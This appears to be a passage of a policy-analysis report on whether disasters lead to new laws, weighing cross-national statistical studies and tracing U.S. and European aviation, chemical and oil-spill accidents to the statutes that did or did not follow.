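The clearest positive result in Wanner's study is that progress was more likely when disasters affected a larger share of the population. In his preferred model, each additional 1 percent of the population affected was associated with a chance of progress about 3.5 percentage points higher. The link was stronger in countries where citizens had more say in choosing their government and more freedom to criticise it. He attributes this to voters holding governments responsible for the harm, which gives politicians a reason to act when a disaster affects many of them.

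The result for economic damage is weaker. It was not statistically significant in Wanner's simpler model, and in his preferred model the effect on the chance of progress was significant only at the 10% level. An unusually high death toll made progress less likely, which Wanner finds surprising; he suggests that very deadly disasters may overwhelm a government. The damage result gives little support to the model of Galanis and colleagues, in which economic damage causes the crowding out, because progress was, if anything, more likely after heavy damage.

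The different measures of severity could explain a good part of the disagreement. Suppose floods affect a fifth of a small country's population almost every year. Nohrstedt and colleagues would count such a year as normal and not expect it to prompt new policy, while Wanner would count it as a severe disaster. Unusual harm may have little effect on policy while widespread harm has some.

Timing may matter as much. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured disasters in the same years as the starting score, so a quick reform could raise that score and shrink the measured change. For example, a country with a score of 3 could have a flood in 2008, reform in 2009 and then stay at 4. If its first report gave 3 and its second 4, its starting score would be 3.5 and its measured change only 0.5. If it filed only the second report, its measured change would be zero. Only 61 countries filed a report in the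 first round, so at least 24 of the 85 had a starting score that came entirely from the second. The design would therefore miss some of the fastest reforms, the kind that the idea of a policy window predicts.

Each report Wanner uses covers two years, so he can't tell whether a country improved its policies before or after a disaster. Some of his positive results might not be responses to disasters.

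A third difference is that Nohrstedt and colleagues tested deaths, damage and people affected separately, while Wanner put them in one model. Deaths and damage often rise together, so if damage encourages reform and deaths discourage it by about the same amount, a researcher who looks at either alone will see no effect. But a model with closely related factors can also give them opposite signs by accident. This is a real risk in Wanner's model, which has nearly twenty factors for about 110 observations.

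Both studies also rely on what governments reported about themselves. Togo's score fell by 1.21 points on a five-point scale. It is at least as likely that a different official filled in the form or understood the questions differently as that the country's protection against disasters got that much worse. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that countries had little reason to lie, because the framework was voluntary and they gained nothing by exaggerating. Honest inconsistency would still remain, and it tends to hide real associations. Nohrstedt and colleagues also note that several countries with large reported improvements, including Burundi and Guinea-Bissau, score poorly on political rights. This makes it harder to treat the scores as a measure of what voters obtained, though it doesn't contradict Wanner's result about accountability, which concerns the response to widespread harm.

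The evidence against a strong effect is somewhat better. It covers more countries and holds up under more checks, and some of Wanner's results support it. He examined why some countries started the programme with higher scores than others. If disasters regularly led to better policies, countries with a worse history of disasters should have started with higher scores. Disaster history explained about 5 percent of the variation and was not statistically significant. When he added development aid, school enrolment and either income or the effectiveness of government, the model explained almost half of it. So the average natural disaster probably does little to change national policy. An effect of widespread harm in accountable countries is plausible, but confirming it would need a study that can establish whether the harm or the policy change came first.

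### The accidents that led to nothing

How scholars choose their cases explains much of the apparent conflict between the weak average in the 85-country study and the famous disasters that led to laws. If they pick disasters because a law followed, they can't learn how often laws follow disasters. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable.

Suppose a country has 200 serious accidents in a century and passes a major safety law within two years of 10 of them. A historian who starts with the 10 laws will find an accident before each and may conclude that accidents produce laws, even though 95 percent of the accidents were not followed by one. The 5 percent rate also means little without a comparison to periods that had no accident. If the country passed such laws in 5 percent of those two-year periods too, the accidents made no difference.

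The same mistake can produce false explanations of success. If a senator had a bill already drafted in all 10 cases that led to laws, the historian may conclude that a ready bill turns an accident into a law. But a senator might also have had a bill ready in 150 of the 190 forgotten accidents. Some of the evidence behind Kingdon's three streams has this problem. It consists of cases in which a problem, a proposal and favourable politics came together before a law, but a reader also needs to know how often they came together and no law followed.

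Fame makes the problem worse, because people remember disasters partly for the laws that followed them. Scholars would probably write less about the *Exxon Valdez* if the Oil Pollution Act had not followed it.

Giordono and her co-authors avoided the trap by choosing cases in which extreme weather had the potential to be a focusing event, whatever the community did next. Birkland uses the word "potential" for the same reason. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* avoids it by comparing the floods that changed Swiss policy over two centuries with those that didn't. It looks at the flood itself and at the media, politics and existing policy of the time. Staying within one country also removes some of the differences between countries that complicate the global studies, although much else changed in Switzerland over two centuries.

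Large databases can be biased in the other direction. EM-DAT recorded 10,976 natural disasters between 1970 and 2011, or about 260 a year. Most were not the rare, shocking events Birkland had in mind, and averaging in so many routine floods and storms could hide a strong effect from a few exceptional ones. Nohrstedt and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring each country's disasters against its own past, but they still added them together over several years.

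Their measure also leaves out reforms that no single government made. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, countries set up a shared warning system for the region, and the European Union changed its flood policy after severe floods in 2002. These reforms either predate the national scores or fall outside them. Countries can also learn from disasters abroad, but neither global study tests for this. If a disaster in one country prompts reform in another, a study that compares each country's reforms only with its own disasters will count that reform as unrelated to any disaster.

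Case studies can't show how likely an event is to change policy, but they can show that a particular event changed a vote or revived a bill, which a correlation can't.

### From storms to industrial accidents

Most of this research concerns natural hazards because floods and storms are common enough for statistical analysis. Some of its findings should apply to industrial accidents too. Death tolls are a poor predictor of what governments will do. Politics also matters, since in the 15 American cases the same kind of event had different effects in Democratic and Republican communities.

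Other features of natural disasters don't apply to industrial accidents. A storm has no owner, so people mostly blame officials for poor preparation or a slow response. After an industrial accident, they can also blame an operator that broke the rules, a regulator that allowed it to, or the technology itself. This gives advocates of a law a clear target, but it also creates an opponent with lawyers, lobbyists and a lot of money at stake. Natural-hazard data can't show which effect is stronger, because both are weak or absent in most floods and earthquakes. Birkland's testimony suggests that the answer varies by industry.

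The remedies also differ. The Hyogo scores cover planning, warning and education, which few people oppose in principle, and governments often fail to improve them because they lack money or have other priorities. Industrial safety laws usually force companies to change equipment or stop an activity. Even the strictest chemical safety law could leave a country's Hyogo scores almost unchanged.

Researchers could repeat the global studies for technological disasters. The Hyogo Framework covered technological hazards and EM-DAT records technological disasters, but Wanner deliberately left them out and suggests studying them in later work. Such a study would need a better measure of policy, such as the number and strength of safety laws. Researchers would also need to add events to the database by hand, because EM-DAT includes only events that involve deaths, people affected, an emergency or a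 call for help. That leaves out large events that cause only financial damage, and most near misses. Near misses may matter because the response to avian influenza suggests that a small harm can alarm legislators if they think a much larger one could follow.

There would still be few events to study. A country may have hundreds of floods in the time an industry has two or three major accidents, and a regression on two or three cases has almost no power to separate the effect of an accident from that of an election or a change in the economy. Combining industries would give researchers a larger sample, but they would be averaging accidents as different as oil spills and reactor failures, and in Birkland's data the average would not describe either type.

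## Case histories of aviation accidents and the laws that followed

Two or three accidents are too few for a regression, but a researcher can trace each one from the crash to the statute and ask where the law's provisions came from. American aviation suits this method because its major accidents are well documented and most of them led to bills in Congress. Four of the five cases below are famous partly because a law followed, so they can't show how often accidents lead to laws, but they do show what legislators had ready at the time of the crash and how long it took to pass.

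| Accident | Deaths | Law | Signed | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, June 30, 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act | August 23, 1958 | Nearly 26 months |
| Airliner and light aircraft collide over Cerritos, California, August 31, 1986 | 82 | Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act | December 30, 1987 | 16 months |
| Colgan Air 3407 crashes near Buffalo, New York, February 12, 2009 | 50 | Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act | August 1, 2010 | Nearly 18 months |
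| Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crash, October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019 | 189 and 157 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | December 27, 2020 | 21 months from the second crash |
| Airliner and Army helicopter collide near Washington, January 29, 2025 | 67 | None by early December 2026 | | More than 22 months so far |

### Why aviation is prone to focusing events

One reason is that an airliner crash can kill many people at once, unlike most road accidents. Another is that aviation has a permanent investigator, which most dangerous industries lack. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates civil aircraft accidents. It can't make rules, but it determines the probable cause of an accident and sends recommendations to those who can, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates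 flying.

This arrangement helps a crash lead to a law. Congress usually receives an official account of the cause and a list of remedies within a year or two. Recommendations that the FAA declines stay on the record, and the next similar accident revives them. In Kingdon's terms, the investigator keeps supplying proposals to the policy stream. The NTSB also coordinates federal help for victims' families, as it told Congress in its testimony on the Washington collision (NTSB 2026). This brings the families into contact, which probably makes it easier for them to organise, and organised families have pressed for most of the recent laws.

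A standing investigator can also slow things down, because anyone who dislikes a bill can reasonably ask Congress to wait for the final report.

### The Grand Canyon and two smaller collisions

In 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon. They were flying in uncongested airspace under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes the collision as "a major factor" in the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, the FAA's original name.

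However, the work that led to the agency had started before the crash. On February 10, 1956, nearly five months earlier, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan the country's aviation facilities. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* describes how Curtis had engineers studying future demand for airports and air traffic control when the airliners collided. A House subcommittee had also opened hearings that covered air traffic control, the arrival of commercial jets and the joint use of airports by military and civil aircraft, according to an FAA chronology (2022).

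Curtis delivered his plan in May 1957, attributing the system's failings to both its technology and its organisation. Eisenhower later told Congress that the collision had given "dramatic support" to the case for change. But two years after the collision, Congress had created only a temporary board to modernise the airways, and no single agency controlled the airspace.

Two more collisions, both between an airliner and a military jet, killed 49 people near Las Vegas in April 1958 and 12 near Brunswick, Maryland, on May 20. The next day Senator Mike Monroney and Representative Oren Harris introduced bills to create the agency, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. Most of the text must have existed already, since nobody could draft a reorganisation of a country's aviation authorities overnight. Eisenhower endorsed the legislation on June 13, committees in both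 chambers cleared it in July, and he signed it on August 23, a date Snider (2018) also gives in *Today in Aviation History*.

The enactment lag is therefore nearly 26 months if counted from the Grand Canyon collision and about three months if counted from Brunswick. The shorter figure is a poor guide to how fast Congress can act, because it leaves out the two years in which Curtis worked out a plan. But counting from the Grand Canyon gives that collision too much credit for the law. Monroney's bill put civil and military flying under common management, and the smaller collisions showed the danger of managing them separately, whereas the Grand Canyon collision involved two civil aircraft.

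Airlines were also about to introduce passenger jets, which would have strained the old system even without the collisions. The collisions probably affected the timing of the agency's creation more than its design.

### San Diego, Cerritos and a device that was ready

On August 31, 1986, a small Piper aircraft strayed without clearance into the controlled airspace around Los Angeles and hit an Aeroméxico DC-9 over the suburb of Cerritos. All 67 people in the two aircraft died, along with 15 on the ground. The NTSB mainly blamed the limits of an air traffic control system that relied on controllers noticing the small aircraft and on pilots seeing each other.

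An almost identical accident had happened eight years earlier, in September 1978, when an airliner struck a light aircraft over San Diego, killing 144 people. The FAA stepped up its research into collision-avoidance systems, but Congress did not require airlines to install them.

The two responses probably differed because in 1986 there was a collision warning system that could be required. The size of the disasters doesn't easily explain the difference, since the earlier one killed more people. Engineers had worked on airborne collision warning since the Grand Canyon collision, and in 1981 the FAA settled on a design called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out from the replies whether one is on a collision course, and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Trial versions had already flown on airliners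 by the time of the Cerritos collision.

Members of Congress who thought the FAA was moving too slowly could now point to a working device and a recent disaster. On December 30, 1987, 16 months after the accident, President Reagan signed an act that gave airlines four years to put TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. In 1989 Congress allowed an extension to the end of 1993, so some airliners could fly without TCAS for seven years after the accident.

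This comparison has only two cases, and politics had also changed between them. It is still a better test of Kingdon's policy stream than a single success would be, because one disaster led to a mandate and a similar one did not.

### Security laws made of older ideas

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Many people suspected a bomb. Birkland notes that the explosion resembled the 1988 Pan Am bombing over Lockerbie, which security experts still remembered well. Within three months, a presidential commission had recommended better explosives detection and Congress had passed new security provisions.

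The investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a nearly empty tank. Engineers already knew of that danger, and according to Birkland the Boeing 747's designers gave some early thought to filling the tank's empty space with inert gas. The FAA did not issue a rule to reduce the danger until 2008, twelve years after the accident. Advocates of tighter security had meanwhile used the accident to support their case, although it was not an attack.

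President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. Roger Cobb and David Primo, quoted in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), judged that many of the changes were unprecedented in scope and speed but that "none of the issues was new to the political agenda." In a 2004 article, Birkland compared the ideas in aviation security debates with the events that preceded them. He found that Lockerbie and TWA 800 had allowed Congress and specialists to debate most of the ideas thoroughly, so they were already "on the shelf" in 2001.

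Some provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 had little to do with the September 11 hijackings. The act required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, but the hijackers had not needed a bomb in the hold. The baggage rule responded to the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. It may well have been sensible, since terrorists had used that method before. Congress could pass the act within ten weeks of the attacks because it drew on earlier proposals, not because it had worked out the lessons of the attacks in that time.

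### Colgan Air and the 1,500-hour rule

Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop that a regional airline was flying for Continental, lost speed on its approach to Buffalo on the night of February 12, 2009. When a device shook the control column to warn of a stall, the captain pulled the column back instead of easing it forward. The aircraft stalled and fell onto a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

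The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause. It also criticised the crew for not monitoring their airspeed and for chatting when they should have been concentrating, and it faulted Colgan's procedures for flying in icing conditions. Both pilots were probably tired. The captain had failed several flight tests over his career, and Colgan did not know about all of them.

Relatives of the dead formed a group, visited congressional offices repeatedly and attended hearings for years. The House passed a safety bill by 409 votes to 11 in October 2009, and President Obama signed the final act on August 1, 2010. It ordered new limits on pilots' working hours, which the NTSB had wanted since at least 1990, better training in recognising and recovering from stalls, and a database of pilots' records. Each provision addressed something the investigators had found.

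The best-known provision is less closely connected to the crash. Before the act, a first officer, the second-in-command, could join an American airline with a commercial licence, which required about 250 hours of flying. The act required first officers to hold the airline transport pilot certificate that captains already needed, which usually required at least 1,500 hours. The FAA put the change into effect in 2013, with lower minimums for military pilots (750 hours) and graduates of approved university courses (1,000 or 1,250).

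The captain of Flight 3407 had about 3,400 flight hours and already held an airline transport pilot certificate. The first officer had more than 2,200 hours. Both exceeded the 1,500-hour minimum that Congress set after the crash.

Regional airlines argue that the rule would not have prevented the accident that led to it, and that it has made pilots scarcer and caused small towns to lose air service. They also doubt that flight hours measure skill. Many young pilots build up hours by teaching beginners in single-engine aircraft in good weather, which does little to prepare them for ice or a stalling turboprop. European airlines hire first officers with a few hundred hours after intensive training, and these airlines have a comparable safety record.

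Pilots' unions and the families reply that the relevant figure is the captain's hours when Colgan hired him, which were only a little over 600. Under the new rule he would have had to gain more experience, and perhaps show his weaknesses, before he carried passengers. The certificate also requires harder tests and a course that includes stalls in a simulator. The unions rely above all on the safety record since the crash. Between 2003 and Colgan, five American passenger airliners crashed with more than ten deaths each, all of them flown by regional or small carriers. No American passenger airliner had a crash that deadly for almost sixteen years afterwards.

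That record is too good to be luck. But it doesn't prove that the hours rule was responsible, because the rest of the act took effect in the same years and airlines were also sharing more data on near misses. At least two of the five earlier crashes had mechanical causes, a maintenance error in one and wing cracks in the other, so something other than pilots' experience must have improved as well. Europe's record also counts against the idea that 1,500 hours is necessary. The rule may do some good by keeping weak candidates out of airliners for longer, but the case for the training and fatigue provisions is stronger.

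Congress could extend the airline transport pilot certificate requirement from captains to first officers without inventing a new standard. The rule was also easy to explain to people who had just learned that an airline could hire a first officer with 250 flight hours. Because the act had several provisions, it could include one only loosely related to the crash of Flight 3407, and nobody had to prove that each would have prevented the accident.

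### The 737 MAX and a grounding that needed no new law

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed down the nose of the new Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

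After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of this estimate a year later, from a congressional hearing. Within three days of the second crash, regulators had grounded the aircraft in China (March 11), Europe (March 12) and the United States (March 13). They reacted to a second accident much as Kingdon would have expected, but the FAA's own estimate should have been enough evidence to act before it happened.

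The grounding could happen quickly because regulators already had the legal power to order it. The FAA kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months, until it approved Boeing's changes in November 2020. President Trump signed the new law on December 27, more than a month after the FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly again. The law therefore came too late to help repair the 737 MAX and instead addressed how the FAA would approve future aircraft.

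For decades the FAA had delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised its supervision of them in 2011 and 2015. Congress nevertheless passed a law telling the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, as Boeing and other manufacturers wanted. It took effect on October 5, 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. The 2020 act instead tightened oversight, requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who did delegated work and manufacturers to disclose systems such as MCAS. Representatives Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen and Senators Roger Wicker and Maria Cantwell were among those who led it.

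This case fits poorly with Birkland's revised theory, in which an event speeds up a trend or breaks a deadlock but does not create new politics. The two crashes led to the reversal of a policy adopted less than a month before the first. Birkland could fairly answer that delegation already had critics and the crashes helped them prevail. Even so, a forecaster who extended the trend of October 2018 would have got the law wrong.

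The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss that deadline, and Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit would confuse pilots who switched between versions. In December 2022, two years after passing the act, Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety changes to the fleet.

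### The Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers died. Twenty-eight of the dead were members of the figure skating community, a good example of what Birkland calls a community of interest. The jet carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system, but TCAS does not issue climb or descend instructions when an aircraft is close to the ground, and the two aircraft collided at roughly 300 feet.

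The existing proposal concerned a newer system, ADS-B. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but are not required to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families* (2026). The helicopter was not using ADS-B Out that night because the Army treated its training flight as sensitive.

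Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act six months after the collision. It would generally require ADS-B In and end the exception for military training flights. It would also repeal a law that Congress passed in 2025, after the collision, exempting certain military helicopters around Washington from broadcasting their positions. The Senate approved the bill by unanimous consent on December 17, 2025.

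Six weeks later the NTSB finished its investigation and blamed "systemic failures" in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). On February 20, House members led by Larsen and Sam Graves introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which its sponsors said addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations. On February 23 the Pentagon withdrew its support for the ROTOR Act. Its spokesman said the Senate bill would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens" and security risks (FOX 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). Cruz and Cantwell answered that the bill made exceptions for certain classified flights.

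The House voted the next day under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill failed, 264 to 133 (GovInfo, 2026), but would have passed if one opponent had switched sides.

The House then approved the ALERT Act on April 14 by 396 votes to 10, a margin that AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) took as a sign of broad bipartisan support. By then the bill also required ADS-B In, though it allowed small private aircraft to use portable units. Each chamber had voted overwhelmingly for a safety bill within 15 months of the collision, but neither bill had become law.

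Negotiators spent the following months working on the differences. Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle on November 17, 2026, at an event the families had organised outside the Capitol. The agreement covered only civil aircraft, and the lawmakers had no bill text yet, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. "We do not have a deal on the military provisions," Cantwell said.

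Aviation had returned to the news four days before, when work to replace old copper wiring overloaded two routers and led the FAA to stop flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The families had already planned their gathering and the talks had been going on since the spring, so the stoppage probably did little for the safety bill. Although modernisation work had caused it, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy used the stoppage to raise his request for air traffic control funding from $30 billion to $50 billion. Larsen replied that a figure that changed so quickly was less likely to win support.

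The main obstacle to the safety bill has been a dispute over how far its rules should bind the military, which has more influence in Congress than a regional airline does. Public indifference has not been the main problem, and investigators had already recommended the remedy 17 years before the aircraft collided. Cruz's bill was ready earlier because it relied on that remedy. The House sponsors waited for the full findings, so their bill could cover more of the causes.

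Meanwhile, the FAA had acted without Congress. It restricted helicopters near the airport soon after the collision and has since stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, as KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* describes. In May 2025 it suspended the Army's training flights there after a Black Hawk came too close and two airliners had to abandon their landings. The suspension came within days, perhaps because the collision had happened only four months earlier.

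But the agency can lift such restrictions as easily as it imposed them. The Army planned to resume training flights in December 2026 but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. It now hopes to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, though the FAA had not yet received a formal request. In early December the military provisions were still unsettled. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

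## Case histories of chemical accidents and oil spills

Until 1998, the United States had no equivalent of the NTSB for chemical accidents. After an accident at a plant, legislators could not count on an independent official account of the cause or a standing list of remedies, so the legal response depended more on which proposals other people had ready. The accidents below fall into rough pairs of similar events with different legal results. No two differ in only one respect, so each comparison can weaken an explanation more easily than it can prove one.

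| Accident | Immediate harm | Main statute | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release at Seveso, Italy, July 10, 1976 | No deaths at the time; dioxin contamination | European directive on major accident hazards, June 24, 1982 | Nearly 6 years |
| Gas leak at Bhopal, India, December 3, 1984 | Several thousand deaths | US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, October 17, 1986 | 22 months |
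| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 24, 1989 | About 257,000 barrels of oil | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | Nearly 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 20, 2010 | 11 deaths; about 4.9 million barrels of oil | None comparable | |
| Explosion at West, Texas, April 17, 2013 | 15 deaths | No federal statute | |
| Derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, February 3, 2023 | No deaths at the time; chemical fire and evacuation | None comparable | |

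### Seveso, Bhopal and Institute

In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant north of Milan and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over the town of Seveso and its neighbours. Within days small animals were dying and children had skin sores. The Swiss-owned company took about ten days to tell the authorities about the dioxin, and the authorities began evacuating residents more than two weeks after the release. Seveso therefore does not meet Birkland's condition that everyone learns of the event at about the same time.

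Nobody had a law ready at the European level. The founding treaties did not yet mention the environment, and the European Commission, which drafts European legislation, did not propose a directive until July 1979. (A directive is a law that member countries must write into their own statutes.) The Commission could draw on work in Britain, where officials had been studying major industrial hazards since an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Every government then had to agree, which took nearly three more years. The hardest argument was reportedly over how much a country should have to tell its neighbours about plants near a border.

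France passed a law on hazardous industrial sites nine days after the Seveso release, at about the time the Italian authorities learned what was in the cloud. France had obviously been drafting the law since long before the accident, but a researcher who matched each accident to the next law would still attribute it to Seveso.

In Bhopal, methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticides, escaped at night from a plant run by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and killed thousands of people living nearby. Americans saw pictures of the disaster, but the victims were far away, and industry could argue that American plants were safer.

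Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the same chemical that leaked at Bhopal. The company stopped making it there after the disaster, spent about $5 million on safety equipment and restarted in May 1985. On August 11 a different toxic mixture leaked from the plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. None of them died, but Union Carbide could no longer say that its American operations did not have such accidents.

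Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act fourteen months later. The act required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they held and to notify officials immediately of a dangerous release. It also set up local committees to plan for emergencies and created an annual public register of toxic emissions.

Before either accident, labour and environmental groups had won right-to-know laws in Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983, so Congress had models to copy. It could add similar requirements to the bill renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The taxes that paid for Superfund were due to expire in September 1985, so Congress would have had to write new legislation even without the accident at Institute. The Reagan administration and the chemical manufacturers preferred voluntary measures, but in December 1985 the House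 voted by 212 to 211 to make companies report routine emissions of chemicals that cause long-term illness.

The margin was one vote, so the leak at Institute may well have made the difference, but so might almost anything else. Seveso also counts against the idea that a disaster at home is enough, because it happened in Italy and the law still took six years. The Americans had a text and a legislative deadline, and they needed only a majority in one national legislature, whereas the Europeans needed unanimity among governments.

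The right-to-know act, however, mostly required companies to disclose information, whereas the Seveso directive required them to identify their major hazards and take steps to prevent accidents. Congress ordered comparable prevention rules only in the Clean Air Act Amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed on November 15, 1990. That was five years and eleven months after Bhopal, the same as the gap between Seveso and the directive. The right-to-know act passed sooner partly because it required less of the industry.

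*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency's latest proposal to change the rules, recounts that Congress wanted the first regulation by November 1993, that the agency published it in June 1996, and that the statute gave companies three years to comply. American plants therefore came under the full programme in mid-1999, more than fourteen years after Bhopal. Member countries had to put the European directive into force much earlier, by January 1984.

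European governments have since extended their law several times. They lowered its thresholds in 1987, after Bhopal, and widened its coverage of chemical storage in 1988, after a warehouse fire at Basel poisoned the Rhine. They replaced it with broader versions in 1996 and 2012. Many of these changes followed other accidents, which suggests that having a first law, even one that was slow to pass, makes it easier to strengthen regulation after later disasters. Legislators have already decided to regulate the hazard, so they can debate narrower changes, such as adding a chemical to a list.

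Institute had another serious accident in 2008, when an explosion at the same complex, by then owned by Bayer, killed two workers, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). It was an alarming near miss because the blast happened close to a tank of methyl isocyanate, at a site already well known for its link with Bhopal. Congress held a hearing but changed no law. Bayer stopped making the chemical there in 2011.

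### What the *Exxon Valdez* unblocked

The fourteen-year deadlock before the *Exxon Valdez* spill was unusual because most of the people involved wanted a law. The House and the Senate had each supported oil spill bills during that time, but they disagreed, mainly about whether a federal limit on shipowners' liability should override state laws, some of which set no limit. Oil and shipping companies wanted a single national limit that would match international treaties. Several coastal states and their senators refused to give up their own rules.

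Congress had created a trust fund for spill clean-up in 1986 without authorising anyone to collect the money for it or spend it. After the tanker ran aground, the House gave way on state law, and the final bill passed both chambers without a vote against it. It activated the trust fund, allowing up to $1 billion per spill, raised the limits on liability and required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Oil companies had resisted double hulls since the 1970s, but they could not easily do so in public while crews were washing oil off the beaches of Prince William Sound.

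Birkland has suggested that broadcast technology also contributed to the influence of the Exxon Valdez spill. By 1989 broadcasters could send pictures from Alaska to the rest of the country as events happened, and he doubts that the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier. He can't test this directly. The January 1969 oil well blowout off Santa Barbara had a large influence on later environmental laws, but Santa Barbara is close to the Los Angeles television stations. The case is therefore consistent with his argument as long as the argument is limited to spills in remote places.

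The Oil Pollution Act lasted, but parts of it took effect very slowly. Owners had until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled tankers. The act also required facilities near water to plan for their worst possible spill of oil or other hazardous substances. EPA wrote the oil rule in 1994 but did not write the rule for other hazardous substances until 2024, after environmental groups had sued. That rule gave companies until June 2027 to file their plans. In October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), the agency moved the deadline to June 2030, forty years after Congress required the plans.

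### Two disasters that produced no comparable law

The Deepwater Horizon spill is hard to reconcile with the view that visible damage explains the Oil Pollution Act. In April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig hired by BP, and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days. The government estimated that the well released about nineteen times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, and for weeks television channels carried live video of it pouring out on the seabed.

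When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the proposal closest to being ready would have expanded offshore drilling. Senators were negotiating a climate bill that offered more drilling in return for votes, and President Obama had announced plans to open new areas to drilling three weeks earlier. Legislators had to put together a safety bill during the spill. The simplest part was raising the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million limit on the damages a company must pay after an offshore spill, on top of clean-up costs. Republican senators twice blocked a quick vote on raising the limit to $10 billion, arguing that only the largest companies could then afford to drill, and some Democrats from oil-producing states had similar worries.

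On July 30 the House voted 209 to 193 for a broad bill that would have removed the limit and tightened drilling rules. BP had stopped the flow two weeks earlier. The Senate's Democratic leaders withdrew their version on August 3 because they lacked the votes, and in November the Republicans won the House. Congress did make it easier for the Coast Guard to pay for the response. In 2012 it also directed most of the resulting fines to the Gulf states, a popular measure that did not change how companies drilled.

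Part of the explanation is that the government could do a lot without Congress. Within six months, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling, broke up the agency that had both promoted and policed it, and issued new well rules. BP agreed in June to set aside $20 billion for claims, which made raising the $75 million limit look less urgent. The drilling suspension also turned some of the spill's victims against further restrictions, because people along the Gulf coast worked on the rigs. Few Alaskan fishermen had been in that position in 1989. The department tightened its main rule on controlling wells in 2016, loosened it in 2019 and partly restored it in 2023.

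Senators introduced a bill within four weeks of the East Palestine derailment. The Norfolk Southern freight train derailed because a wheel bearing overheated, and several of its tank cars carried vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastic. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion let crews drain and burn the gas, which produced the black cloud that most people remember. The NTSB concluded in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary.

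Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act with several colleagues on March 1, 2023. It would have tightened rules on the trackside detectors that look for overheating bearings, which were directly relevant to the accident. It would also have required at least two crew members on most freight trains, as railway unions had wanted for years, although the train at East Palestine had three people in its cab. The railways opposed the crew requirement as irrelevant to safety, and leading House Republicans said that Congress should wait for the investigators.

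The Senate's commerce committee approved the bill in May by 16 votes to 11. The full Senate, where opponents could have required 60 votes, never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. By then Brown had lost his seat. Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable law since, though in late 2024 it exempted the railway's payments to residents from tax. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted its own two-person crew rule in April 2024.

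| Case | What people saw | Proposal available | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
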